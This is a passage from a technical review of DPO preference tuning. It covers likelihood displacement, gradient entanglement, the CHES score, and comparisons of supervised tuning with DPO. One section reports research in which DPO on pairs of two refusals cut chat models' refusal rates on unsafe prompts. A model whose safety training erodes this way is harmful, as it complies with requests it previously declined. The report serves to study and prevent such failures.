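The tokens whose likelihood rises most are those whose unembeddings point in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, and they may have little in common with the chosen token.

For example, suppose unembeddings have two coordinates and the second measures negation. Let No be (1, 1), Never (1, 2) and Yes (1, −1). No minus Never is then (0, −1), the direction of less negation. Let h start at zero, so each answer has a probability of one third and the unembeddings do not change on the first step. A step of size 1 in that direction changes the logits of No, Never and Yes by −1, −2 and +1. Their new probabilities are about 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84. No is now more likely than Never, which lowers the loss, but the model usually answers Yes.

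The theorem of Razin and colleagues states this in general. The log-probability of the chosen token falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger the following sum is:

⟨W₊, W₋⟩ + Σ_z π_θ(z | x) · ⟨W_z, W₊ − W₋⟩

where z runs over all tokens other than the chosen and rejected ones. The inner product ⟨W₊, W₋⟩ is large when the two tokens are similar. The sum over z is large when tokens that the model already considers likely lie in the direction of the update. For the word pairs in the table, the part of W₊ − W₋ at right angles to W₊ was longer than the part along it. This fits the finding that words unrelated or opposite to the chosen one can gain, since unembeddings often encode meaning as direction.

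The same analysis limits what the squeezing effect can explain. If h is frozen and only the unembeddings train, the chosen token's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

(1 − π_θ(y⁺ | x) + π_θ(y⁻ | x)) · ‖h‖²

which is never negative. Ren and Sutherland proved the squeezing effect for fixed features, and in that setting the positive term always makes up for what the squeeze takes from the chosen token. Displacement on a one-token pair therefore requires a model whose hidden embeddings move during training. Squeezing may still influence which of the other tokens gain.

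### The CHES score

A longer response has a hidden embedding at every position. Razin and colleagues combine them into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES(y⁺, y⁻) = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

Here H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score means that the two responses are more similar and, according to the theory, that the chosen response's probability will fall more.

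The score approximates the earlier expression ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁺‖², where g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. If this expression is positive, one small DPO update makes the chosen response less likely. For the unembedding part of the gradients, the expression is a weighted sum of inner products between hidden embeddings, with weights between −2 and 2 that depend on how well the model predicts each token. On average, over 69 percent of the weights were positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues examined, so they set every weight to 1. This is crude, but the score can then be computed in one pass of the model over the data, without any gradients.

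They tested it on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm with the same three models. For each model, they ranked the pairs by score and took five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the lowest score, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest score. They ran one epoch of DPO on each subset separately. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores always produced more displacement, for every model. Chosen responses lost much of their probability in the highest-scoring subsets and gained some in the lowest-scoring ones.

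Edit distance (the number of changes that turn one text into the other) and the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings are simpler measures of similarity, but neither predicted when chosen responses would become less likely. In almost all subsets ranked by these measures, the chosen responses became more likely, and the few falls were small.

Some of the score's success may come from response length. Hidden embeddings mostly point in similar directions, and over 99 percent of their inner products were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. In the extreme case where they are all the same unit vector, the score is the chosen response's length multiplied by how much longer the rejected response is. A chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 then score 5,000, while swapping the lengths gives −7,500. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the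 longer one. Ranking pairs by length difference alone would have been a useful additional baseline.

Razin and colleagues therefore select data with a length-normalized version of the score. It divides the inner product by the product of the two responses' lengths, and the squared norm by the square of the chosen response's length. In the extreme case just described, every pair then scores zero.

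### A model that unlearned refusal

The most serious example of displacement comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. They used 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal behaviour, and kept 15 percent for testing. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the chosen response. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model determined which was chosen.

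Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals for more than 70 percent of the prompts. For these prompts, DPO had to make one refusal more likely than another, much as in the example of No and Never. On the training prompts, it lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 percent and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. The rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. The models complied with some requests that they had refused in both original responses.

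Every preference between a refusal and a compliant answer favoured the refusal, so the training had no goal that conflicted with refusing. The size of the fall does depend on the settings. Razin and colleagues chose the largest learning rate at which training remained stable, which was 50 times the rate in their other DPO experiments. A lower rate might have caused a smaller fall.

They compared three remedies:

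| Training data and loss | Approximate number of pairs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own responses, DPO | 370 | Fell sharply |
| The same, with an added SFT term | 370 | Did not fall |
| Human-labelled pairs from other models, DPO | 370 | Did not fall |
| The 5 percent of the model's own pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, DPO | 18 | Rose, and by more than with the SFT term |

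Razin and colleagues tried three strengths of the SFT term and kept the one with the highest refusal rate on the training prompts, so the comparison is fair to this remedy. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also reports, in a study of length-normalized DPO, that an SFT term largely prevents chosen responses from becoming less likely. It leaves open whether they would become less likely in that setting without the term.

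Each human-labelled pair contrasts a refusal with a compliant answer. The chosen responses became more likely in this run, but the run also used responses from other models and a learning rate five times lower.

The filtered run involved much less training than the full run. With a batch size of 32, one epoch on 18 pairs is a single update, compared with about 12 for the full dataset. The refusal rate rose, so the filtered run did more than avoid damage, but it was not compared with a run on a random subset of the same size. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs gave similar results, while keeping more made the refusal rate fall again. The fall could be due to worse pairs, more updates or both.

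Splitting the data by type gives better evidence for the role of similarity. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have higher similarity scores than mixed pairs. When Razin and colleagues trained on either of these two types alone, the refusal rate fell about as much as it did with the full dataset.

Chosen-only SFT on these pairs should not cause the same failure. The chosen response is a refusal whenever either response is, so refusals are at least as common among the chosen responses as among the model's own samples. Imitating the chosen responses should therefore keep the refusal rate the same or raise it. The comparison does not include this run, but it would be a natural baseline, since most of these pairs contain no information about whether to refuse.

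### Near-identical pairs and entangled gradients

Pal and colleagues argued earlier in 2024 that pairs with a small edit distance cause displacement. Yuan and colleagues worked out what happens at each token when the two responses differ by a single word in the middle.

When the chosen and rejected responses differ by one word, training does not change the probability of the text before that word, because the upward push from the chosen response and the downward push from the rejected one cancel. The chosen word itself becomes more likely. The shared text after it becomes less likely in the chosen response, provided that the model predicts this text at least as well after the chosen word as after the rejected one. A token's gradient is larger when the model is less sure of the token, so the downward push on this text is stronger than the upward push. The two contexts are so similar that both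 pushes affect the text in both responses.

For instance, suppose a shared token has a probability of 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.6 after the rejected word, with only one alternative token. By Yuan and colleagues' formula, its log-probability in the chosen response falls by 0.06 per unit of step size. If the two differing words started out equally likely, the chosen word's log-probability rises by 1 per unit. Seventeen such shared tokens are enough to cancel that gain, and more of them make the chosen response less likely overall.

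One experiment used DPO to train GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one became more likely. When both responses continued with the word "sentiment", the chosen one became less likely, and its probability fell further when both also added "based on my judgement". The gradients for the two contrasting words had a negative inner product, while those for the shared words were strongly aligned.

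This is compatible with the finding that edit distance predicts nothing on UltraFeedback. Small edits cause displacement in constructed pairs, but most real pairs differ throughout, and two refusals can be close in meaning while sharing few words. Edit distance is also misleading when it is zero, because the gradients of identical responses cancel and the pair has no effect on training. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found such a pair in UltraFeedback, where both responses are the single word "Female."

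Yuan and colleagues use the term gradient entanglement for the general dependence of each response's log-probability on the other response's gradient. The other explanations have to work through this dependence. Similar words, similar hidden embeddings and long shared endings all matter because they make the inner product of the two gradients large.

For Llama 3-8B after SFT, Yang and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected gradients had a positive inner product in 71.4 percent of UltraFeedback test pairs. At most this share of pairs could lower the probability of their own chosen response in one small DPO step, because the inner product must exceed the squared length of the chosen gradient, which is a stricter condition than being positive. The average chosen response in the test set also lost probability during DPO, so displacement also affects pairs the model did not train on.

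### Model capacity and other prompts

Tajwar and colleagues suggested that a model may lack the capacity to raise the probability of every chosen response, or that many training examples may interfere with each other. Neither condition is necessary for a chosen response to become less likely, because the chosen word lost almost all its probability in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single prompt.

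However, training on more prompts can make displacement worse. Razin and colleagues show that a pair from another prompt also affects the current prompt if the two have similar hidden embeddings, as did all the Persona prompts they checked. The other pair moves probability towards its own chosen token. This lowers the probability of the current prompt's chosen token if the other pair rejects that token. It can also do so if the other pair doesn't involve that token, as long as the model currently assigns a higher probability to the other pair's chosen token than to its rejected one. This is consistent with the effect of adding prompts in Tajwar and colleagues' bandit experiment.

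### The argument from the KL divergence

Another explanation begins with the SFT stage. *From r to Q* (2024), by Rafailov and three co-authors, argues that the likelihood of chosen responses should fall if the reference model has learned to imitate them. The argument uses the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the reference model:

E log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average can't be above zero. It equals zero at the start of DPO, when the two models are identical, and any change in the model's distribution makes it negative. If SFT made the reference model match the distribution of chosen responses exactly, then the average is over chosen responses, and DPO cannot raise it.

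A drop in the likelihood of chosen responses is not necessarily bad. Suppose the reference model produces responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, the chosen responses follow the same distribution, and DPO changes the model's probabilities to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The best response, A, has become more likely, but the average log-ratio over chosen responses is about −0.09 because B and C lost more in relative terms than A gained.

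The argument is correct, but it explains only part of the effect. It holds for any method that changes the model, including further SFT on other data, so it shows nothing specific to the negative gradient. It gives the direction of the change but not its size, so it can't distinguish a fall of 0.09 from one of 50. It also concerns an average over the whole distribution, so individual chosen responses can still become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes the argument as showing that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of the chosen response. That is true only on average, and only if the reference model matches the distribution of chosen responses.

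If the reference model instead writes both responses and a judge sorts them, the average covers chosen and rejected responses together. The chosen responses can then in principle become more likely on average, as most people expect with DPO, provided the rejected ones become less likely by at least as much. In the refusal experiment, which used such pairs, the chosen responses also became less likely.

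Razin and colleagues also repeated the one-token experiment on base models, without the SFT stage. In Llama-3-8B, the chosen word's probability still fell sharply, at most from 0.94 to 0.10 when Yes was preferred over No and from 0.99 to nearly zero when Sure was preferred over Yes. OLMo-1B's largest falls were much smaller than with SFT, while Gemma-2B's was larger when Yes was preferred over No. Chosen words can therefore lose probability without an SFT stage, and the stage's effect on the size of the fall seems to vary by model.

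### When displacement does no harm

A chosen response is only the better of two. If the model can write an even better one, it should give the chosen response less probability. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that, in a single gradient step, a response gains probability if it wins its comparisons more often than the current model implies, and loses probability if it wins less often. If a response wins 60 percent of its comparisons and the model implies 70 percent, DPO correctly lowers its probability, even though it was the chosen response in most of its pairs.

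Displacement can also be harmless on open-ended prompts, because they have many good answers. Razin and colleagues infer that it is often benign in general chat models because DPO has improved them in many experiments. In Tajwar and colleagues' AlpacaFarm runs, reward rose while chosen responses became less likely, which supports this inference.

When a task has few correct answers, probability taken from the chosen response is less likely to move to another good one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning, and it connects this to displacement. Even on these tasks, the total probability of correct solutions is what matters, so the user loses nothing if a model abandons one correct derivation for another. According to Yuan and colleagues, chosen responses are also worth keeping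 when they come from a much stronger model or from expert human writers.

Some reports of displacement may also describe a milder effect, in which chosen responses lose only part of an earlier gain in likelihood. *ACPO* (2026) reports that when models that process images and text were trained with DPO, the implicit reward of chosen responses rose early and then declined to about +2, while that of rejected responses fell to −25. At +2, the chosen responses were still more likely than before DPO, as in four rows of the one-token experiment.

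A curve of chosen log-probabilities can show displacement but not whether it is benign, because the curve does not record which other responses became more likely. Developers have to sample answers from the trained model to find that out. Razin and colleagues discovered the damage to their chat models by generating new answers to the unsafe prompts and counting the refusals.

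## When the chosen responses are strong, supervised tuning comes close to DPO

The effect of the negative gradient depends on where the rejected responses come from. If the model being trained has just written them, most of that gradient averages out, and DPO on a fixed set of good answers becomes nearly the same as SFT on those answers. Pan and colleagues derived this result in their NeurIPS 2025 paper and tested it on an 8-billion-parameter model.

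### Why fresh rejected responses cancel out

In their setting, the chosen responses come from a fixed source, such as a stronger model, with distribution p⁺. The rejected response to each prompt is a new sample from the model at its current stage of training, independent of the chosen one. No judge compares the two, since the chosen response counts as better by assumption. Write r⁺ and r⁻ for the implicit rewards of the two responses, so that the margin is r⁺ − r⁻ and each pair has weight σ(r⁻ − r⁺) in the DPO gradient. When the margin is small, this weight is close to a straight line:

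σ(r⁻ − r⁺) ≈ 1/2 − (r⁺ − r⁻)/4

Take the constant 1/2 first. It gives both parts of the gradient the same fixed weight, so each can be averaged separately. For the rejected part, the average runs over the model's own samples:

Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · ∇log π_θ(y | x) = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity π·∇log π = ∇π, and the second uses the fact that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a response has probability 0.2 and its own logit. The derivative of the sampled response's log-probability with respect to that logit is 0.8 when the model samples this response and −0.2 when it samples another, so the average is 0.2 · 0.8 − 0.8 · 0.2 = 0. The leading negative term therefore vanishes, leaving β/2 times the SFT gradient.

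The second part of the expansion, (r⁺ − r⁻)/4, multiplies both gradients and so gives four products. The product of r⁺ with the rejected gradient averages to zero, because the two responses are independent. The product of r⁻ with the rejected gradient averages to β times the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference model. The other two products contain the chosen gradient, so they only change how much weight SFT gives to each chosen response. Leaving this reweighting out gives the short form of the theorem:

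∇L_DPO ≈ (β/2) · ∇[ −E log π_θ(y⁺ | x) + (β/2) · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ]

The first term in the brackets is the SFT loss, and the second pulls the model towards the reference model. This pull is weak at the usual settings. With beta at 0.1, a divergence of 20 carries the same penalty as a drop of 1 in the average log-probability of the chosen responses.

The short form is slightly inconsistent because it omits the reweighting but keeps the pull, and both are of the same order in beta. Pan and colleagues expect the reweighting to strengthen the SFT term, reasoning that the model's own samples tend to have higher implicit rewards. But successful training raises r⁺ above r⁻ for much of the run, which lowers the weight below one half. It is safest to treat this form of DPO as SFT to a first approximation, with corrections that grow as the model moves away from the reference.

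### Where the approximation fails

The cancellation requires rejected responses freshly sampled from the current model. Let p⁺ and q be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. With one free logit per response, SFT pushes the logit of response y by p⁺(y) − π_θ(y), which falls to zero once the model matches the chosen responses. To leading order, DPO pushes the same logit in proportion to p⁺(y) − q(y), so the two pushes are proportional when q = π_θ.

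Suppose a response makes up 60 percent of the chosen responses, and the starting model produces it 20 percent of the time. The rejected responses also come from the starting model. Both methods initially push the response's logit up by 0.4. Once the model produces it 60 percent of the time, SFT stops pushing, and so does DPO if the rejected responses are sampled from the current model. DPO with the original rejected responses still pushes by 0.4, slowed only by its falling weight. This is why DPO on a fixed dataset can go past the distribution of the chosen responses, as the formula for its optimum also implies.

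When the rejected responses come from another model, the condition fails from the first update onward. DPO then lowers the probability of whatever that other model produces more often than the source of the chosen responses does, regardless of how often the trained model produces it.

Beta needs to be small only because the straight-line approximation requires a small margin. At a margin of 1, the line gives a weight of 0.25, close to the true 0.27, but at a margin of 2 it gives 0, while the true weight is 0.12. With a larger beta, smaller gaps between the log-ratios produce these margins, but responses of several hundred tokens can reach a margin of 1 even when beta is 0.1.

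Dependence between the two responses also matters, but at first it affects only the size of the DPO step. In the standard pipeline, the model writes both responses and a judge picks the better one. The rejected gradient no longer averages to zero, because losing responses are not a random sample of the model's outputs. The chosen and rejected gradients still sum to zero on average, so the rejected average is the negative of the chosen one. Because DPO subtracts the rejected gradient, its first step points in the same direction as chosen-only SFT and is twice as large. The methods diverge later, as the model changes and the pairs no longer reflect what it would write.

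Even under ideal conditions, the cancellation holds only on average, so a batch with one rejected response per prompt leaves some noise in every update.

### The test on Tülu 3

Pan and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a model that the Allen Institute for AI had trained with SFT but not yet with preferences. They took 41,633 filtered prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Each prompt had five responses, which a reward model ranked as best, high, medium, low and worst.

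One copy of the model was trained with SFT on the best responses, and another with DPO, using the same responses as chosen and its own fresh samples as rejected. The main measure was the length-corrected win rate against a fixed set of answers on AlpacaEval 2. The other tests covered factual knowledge (MMLU), following precise instructions (IFEval), resistance to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

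| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Open Assistant 2, chosen-only SFT | 18.7 | 60.4 | 71.5 | 46.9 | 78.7 |
| Open Assistant 2, online DPO | 19.0 | 60.6 | 71.8 | 47.5 | 78.6 |
| UltraFeedback, chosen-only SFT | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| UltraFeedback, online DPO | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |

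On AlpacaEval 2, chosen-only SFT achieved 93 percent of online DPO's gain with UltraFeedback and 95 percent with Open Assistant 2. It also took less computation, because online DPO has to generate a new response for every prompt it trains on.

Online DPO scored slightly higher in nine of the ten comparisons, so it may have a small real advantage. The scores are averages of three runs, but the table doesn't show how much the runs varied. Pan and colleagues report only one peak learning rate per method, 0.000001 for SFT and half that for DPO. The SFT rate is a twentieth of the one in the Zephyr recipe, so a search over learning rates might have closed the gap or reversed it.

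### Varying one response at a time

Pan and colleagues used the same five quality levels to test which response in a pair matters more to ordinary offline DPO. They first kept the worst response as the rejected one and improved the chosen one, then kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. The quality gap in the table is the difference between the average reward-model scores of the two responses.

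| Chosen response | Rejected response | Quality gap | AlpacaEval 2, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 3.64 | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.36 | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 5.32 | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 7.61 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 3.97 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 3.25 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 2.29 | 33.6 |

Better chosen responses raised the score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected responses moved it by only 2.9. Results were similar on Open Assistant 2, where the score varied by 5.7 points across chosen responses and 1.7 across rejected ones.

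The first design exaggerates the importance of the chosen response, because improving it while the rejected response stays fixed also widens the quality gap. Comparing the table's low over worst and best over low rows largely avoids this problem, because their gaps are similar (3.64 and 3.97). Their scores are 25.8 and 34.5, so most of the 10.7 points seem to come from better chosen responses, with perhaps 2 from the wider gap.

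Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from UltraFeedback to separate the two effects. Four combine a large or small gap with chosen responses of high or low quality. The other two are counterfactual datasets, each pairing the chosen responses of one dataset with the rejected responses of another.

| Dataset | Average score of chosen responses | Quality gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, large gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
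| The same chosen responses, smaller gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| High quality, small gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| The same chosen responses, larger gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| Low quality, large gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| Low quality, small gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

When the chosen responses are identical, a larger gap between chosen and rejected responses adds only 0.8 or 1.4 points. Better chosen responses at a similar gap add 7.1 or 8.7 points. A larger gap seems to add more among the first four datasets, 3.0 or 4.6 points, but the datasets with large gaps also have better chosen responses.

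These changes differ in size, so comparing them per point of reward-model score is fairer. A one-point improvement in the chosen responses corresponds to a gain of 2.3 to 4.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, while a one-point increase in the gap between chosen and rejected responses corresponds to a gain of 0.3 to 0.9. The first comparison holds the gap constant, so the rejected responses improve along with the chosen ones.

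All of these experiments measure quality by the score of one reward model. Pan and colleagues defend this choice by reporting that the reward model and a language-model judge ranked responses differently for 10,000 prompts, and that DPO worked better on data filtered by the reward model.

DPO may still need the rejected responses even though it is not very sensitive to their quality. Another experiment suggests that their source matters more than their score. Pan and colleagues started with the best-over-low pairs and replaced 10 percent of them with pairs that included the best of eight samples from the starting model. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4, a larger change than they saw when varying the quality of the rejected responses from worst to high. Replacing 20 percent gave 39.2. TruthfulQA fell by about 2 points in both cases.

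It is unclear how much of that gain came from the rejected responses. The published procedure replaces the original chosen response with the model's own answer whenever the reward model scores that answer higher, but Pan and colleagues list the chosen responses as unchanged.

When the chosen responses were weaker, the same replacement raised the score from 25.8 to at most 27.7. The 25.8 baseline appears to be mislabelled, because its scores match those of the low-over-worst pairs but its listed quality is that of the medium responses. The gain is at most 1 point over the medium-over-worst pairs, which scored 26.7.

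### Ordinary DPO on the same chosen responses

Pan and colleagues compare chosen-only SFT only with online DPO. Their results can also be used to compare it with ordinary offline DPO, because chosen-only SFT and offline DPO both used the best response to each prompt. The next table gives the scores of each version of DPO minus those of chosen-only SFT on UltraFeedback.

| Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
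|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample from the model | +1.8 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Worst | +0.7 | +3.2 | +3.3 | +5.1 | +0.9 |
| Low | −1.3 | +1.8 | +2.8 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| Medium | −1.6 | +1.7 | +2.6 | +2.3 | +0.7 |
| High | −2.2 | +0.9 | +1.9 | +1.6 | −0.5 |

On AlpacaEval 2, which measures general chat quality, chosen-only SFT did better than three of the four offline versions. But every offline version beat it on MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA. With the worst responses as rejected, DPO scored 64.8 against SFT's 61.6 on MMLU, 77.4 against 74.1 on IFEval, and 62.2 against 57.1 on TruthfulQA. These results suggest that the rejected responses add more than the chat scores alone would indicate.

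The full table also supports the theorem better than the chat scores alone do. Outside AlpacaEval 2, online DPO stayed within 1 point of SFT on every test, as one would expect if the negative gradient mostly cancels. Offline DPO, whose rejected responses came from elsewhere, differed from SFT by more than 1 point on at least one test. On Open Assistant 2, for example, SFT lowered MMLU from 62.1 to 60.4 and online DPO lowered it to 60.6, but all four offline versions raised it slightly, to between 62.6 and 62.8.

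One likely reason is that SFT, unlike DPO, also teaches habits that the chosen and rejected responses share, which may cause the model to lose some of its earlier abilities. The negative part of DPO may also contribute. In Wang and colleagues' endpoint probing, it steered the model late in training on unfamiliar prompts but not on familiar ones, and MMLU and IFEval look little like the training prompts. Neither explanation was tested directly here, and a different learning rate for SFT could change the size of these gaps.

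### Imitating the judge

The idea that better targets could replace the preference stage predates this work. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that popular training recipes used GPT-3.5 to write the SFT answers but the stronger GPT-4 to judge the preference pairs. A gain from the preference stage might therefore only make up for weak SFT targets.

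The experiments used several open models, including Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek, with prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with ChatGPT. The usual recipe was SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10 percent of the prompts, followed by DPO on the other 90 percent. Each DPO pair held one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the model itself, and GPT-4 labelled the better one. The alternative was SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 also judged the final comparison, which should have favoured DPO because the DPO models were trained on GPT-4's preferences.

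Adding DPO after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers usually raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But SFT alone on GPT-4's answers matched or beat that combination for every base model, and it did so again when Claude replaced GPT-4 as both the writer of the answers and the judge.

That comparison changes the answers as well as the method, so it doesn't isolate the negative gradient. It does show that researchers can credit DPO with a gain that better SFT targets would have provided. A second experiment by Sharma and colleagues is closer to the question here. GPT-4 wrote the initial SFT answers and one response in each pair, and also judged the pairs. DPO then gave little or no benefit over SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. This resembles the theorem's setting, because GPT-4's answer was presumably the chosen one in most pairs and the other response came from the model at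 the start of DPO.

Sharma and colleagues explain this with a simplified example that has 100 possible actions. A teacher's actions centre on the 80th percentile of reward and a student's on the 40th. SFT on the teacher's actions gets a higher reward than preference optimization on pairs of the student's own actions, because those pairs contain hardly any good actions to reinforce. This supports imitating a much stronger teacher, but it doesn't fit their main experiments very well, because half of the responses in the preference pairs in those experiments came from the teacher. They also expect the result to reverse if the student sometimes produces actions above the teacher's level.

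The student model also limited what DPO could achieve. Llama-7B won 45.0 percent of comparisons after DPO on pairs containing its own responses and 47.6 percent after DPO on pairs containing Mistral-7B's. Mistral-7B won 71.1 percent with its own responses and 68.5 percent with Llama-7B's. Swapping the data changed each model's win rate by 2.6 points, which is within the margin of error, and the difference between the two models was about ten times as large.

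Sharma and colleagues caution that their conclusion may not extend to human feedback. People often find it easier to recognize an excellent answer than to write one, so human-written SFT targets may be worse than the answers the same people would prefer. This problem does not arise with language models, and generating an answer with a model can cost less than using it to compare two long answers.

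### Evidence from 2026

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) reports a case where chosen-only SFT worked better than DPO. The task was to fill a gap in the middle of a program without using functions that don't exist. Each pair contained the correct code and a deliberately difficult wrong completion. SFT on the correct code scored within 1 point of ORPO, a method that combines imitation with contrast, in exact-match accuracy, while DPO collapsed on the same pairs.

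The proposed explanation is that the task depends on stopping at the right place. The correct completions are short and end where the gap ends, so imitating them also teaches the model when to stop. A model trained with DPO only has to move away from the rejected completion, which it can do by writing past the end of the gap.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, argue that the choice of rejected responses matters even when the chosen ones are strong. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 programming problems. They then applied DPO on 24,248 new problems, using a correct GPT-4o solution as the chosen response and a program that failed at least one test as the rejected one. For each model, they varied only the source of the failing programs.

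Programs from smaller models worked better than the student's own failures in all 18 combinations tested. The share of held-out problems that the 14-billion-parameter student solved rose from 59.73 to 63.28 percent as failures from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model gradually replaced those from a model of the student's own size. The effect also appeared in mathematics, where failures from a 3-billion-parameter model improved the same student by 1.9 points, compared with 3.1 points in programming.

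This result conflicts with the quality-level experiments less than it seems to. Pan and colleagues varied how good the rejected responses were, whereas here all the rejected programs were wrong and what varied was who wrote them. The theorem suggests why the student's own failures would add little, since they resemble fresh samples from the model, for which the negative gradient mostly cancels. The match is rough because Cai and colleagues kept only the failures and did not generate new ones during training.

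They also tested what the model learns from a rejected program:

- Meaningless text of the same length did about as well as further SFT on the chosen solutions for the three largest students.
- Failing programs written for other problems beat the meaningless text for every student, by up to 1.28 points.
- The same programs with their tokens shuffled still beat it, by up to 0.73 points.

Part of the benefit therefore comes from general features of the smaller models' code, which DPO can use even when a rejected program is unrelated to the problem.

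Cai and colleagues also sampled eight failing programs per problem from one source and selected those to which the reference model assigned either high or low probability. They matched the selected programs by length and by the share of tests passed. When the failures came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using unlikely programs gave 63.14 percent and using likely ones gave 61.88 percent. The squeezing effect would lead us to expect the opposite, since pushing down unlikely text does the most to concentrate probability on the model's top choices. However, the unlikely programs were still recognizable code, so they may not have been improbable enough for squeezing to outweigh their value as contrast.

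The comparison with SFT is less reliable than the comparison between sources. Cai and colleagues ran the additional SFT at DPO's learning rate of 0.0000005, a tenth of the rate they had used in the first stage. Chosen-only SFT might have performed better at a higher rate. The comparison between sources avoids this problem because all its runs used DPO with the same settings.

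## When the chosen responses are weak, the contrast does the work

Chosen-only SFT does well when the chosen responses are better than the model's own. When they are worse, SFT teaches the model to write worse answers. DPO may still improve the model, because the difference between a poor answer and a worse one can show the direction of improvement. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) claims that this difference, the delta, can be enough to improve a model whose own answers are already at least as good as both.

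### The hypothesis and a first test

Let μ(x, y) be the utility of response y to prompt x, measured by human preference or any other quantity one wants to raise. The hypothesis is that some natural preference pairs with μ(x, y⁺) > μ(x, y⁻) meet two conditions. First, the chosen response y⁺ is no better than what the model can already produce, so SFT on it hurts or at best does nothing. Second, preference tuning on the pair raises the utility of the model's responses above μ(x, y⁺). The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, so a pair that fails to help does not refute it.

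In their first test, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining responses and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Chosen-only SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
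| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT lowers scores much more than DPO raises them. For the 8B model, more than half of SFT's drop comes from two instruction-following tests, AlpacaEval 2 (from 24.9 to 8.9) and IFEval (from 78.2 to 59.9). Scores on BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and on a coding test fell by less than 1 point. Imitation seems to have taught the model to respond like an older chatbot without much harm to its reasoning. DPO's gain on the same model is only 0.6 points, so it needs support from more tightly controlled experiments.

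### Three headings over two

In the next experiment, utility was the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per answer before training.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
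| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

In one set of pairs, the chosen response had three headings and the rejected response had two, both fewer than the model usually wrote. After DPO on these pairs, the model turned nearly every word into a heading and produced 27 times as many headings as the chosen responses contained. Reversing the pairs had the opposite effect, and pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect, so the result depends on the direction of the contrast rather than on DPO training itself.

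This is extrapolation, because the pairs fit the rule "more headings are better" as well as they fit "three are better than two", and the DPO loss doesn't specify where to stop. DPO also extrapolated in the length experiments of Tajwar and colleagues, where it shortened answers to a single token. SFT overshot too, producing 24.6 headings after training on answers with nine, but it stayed far closer to its targets than DPO did.

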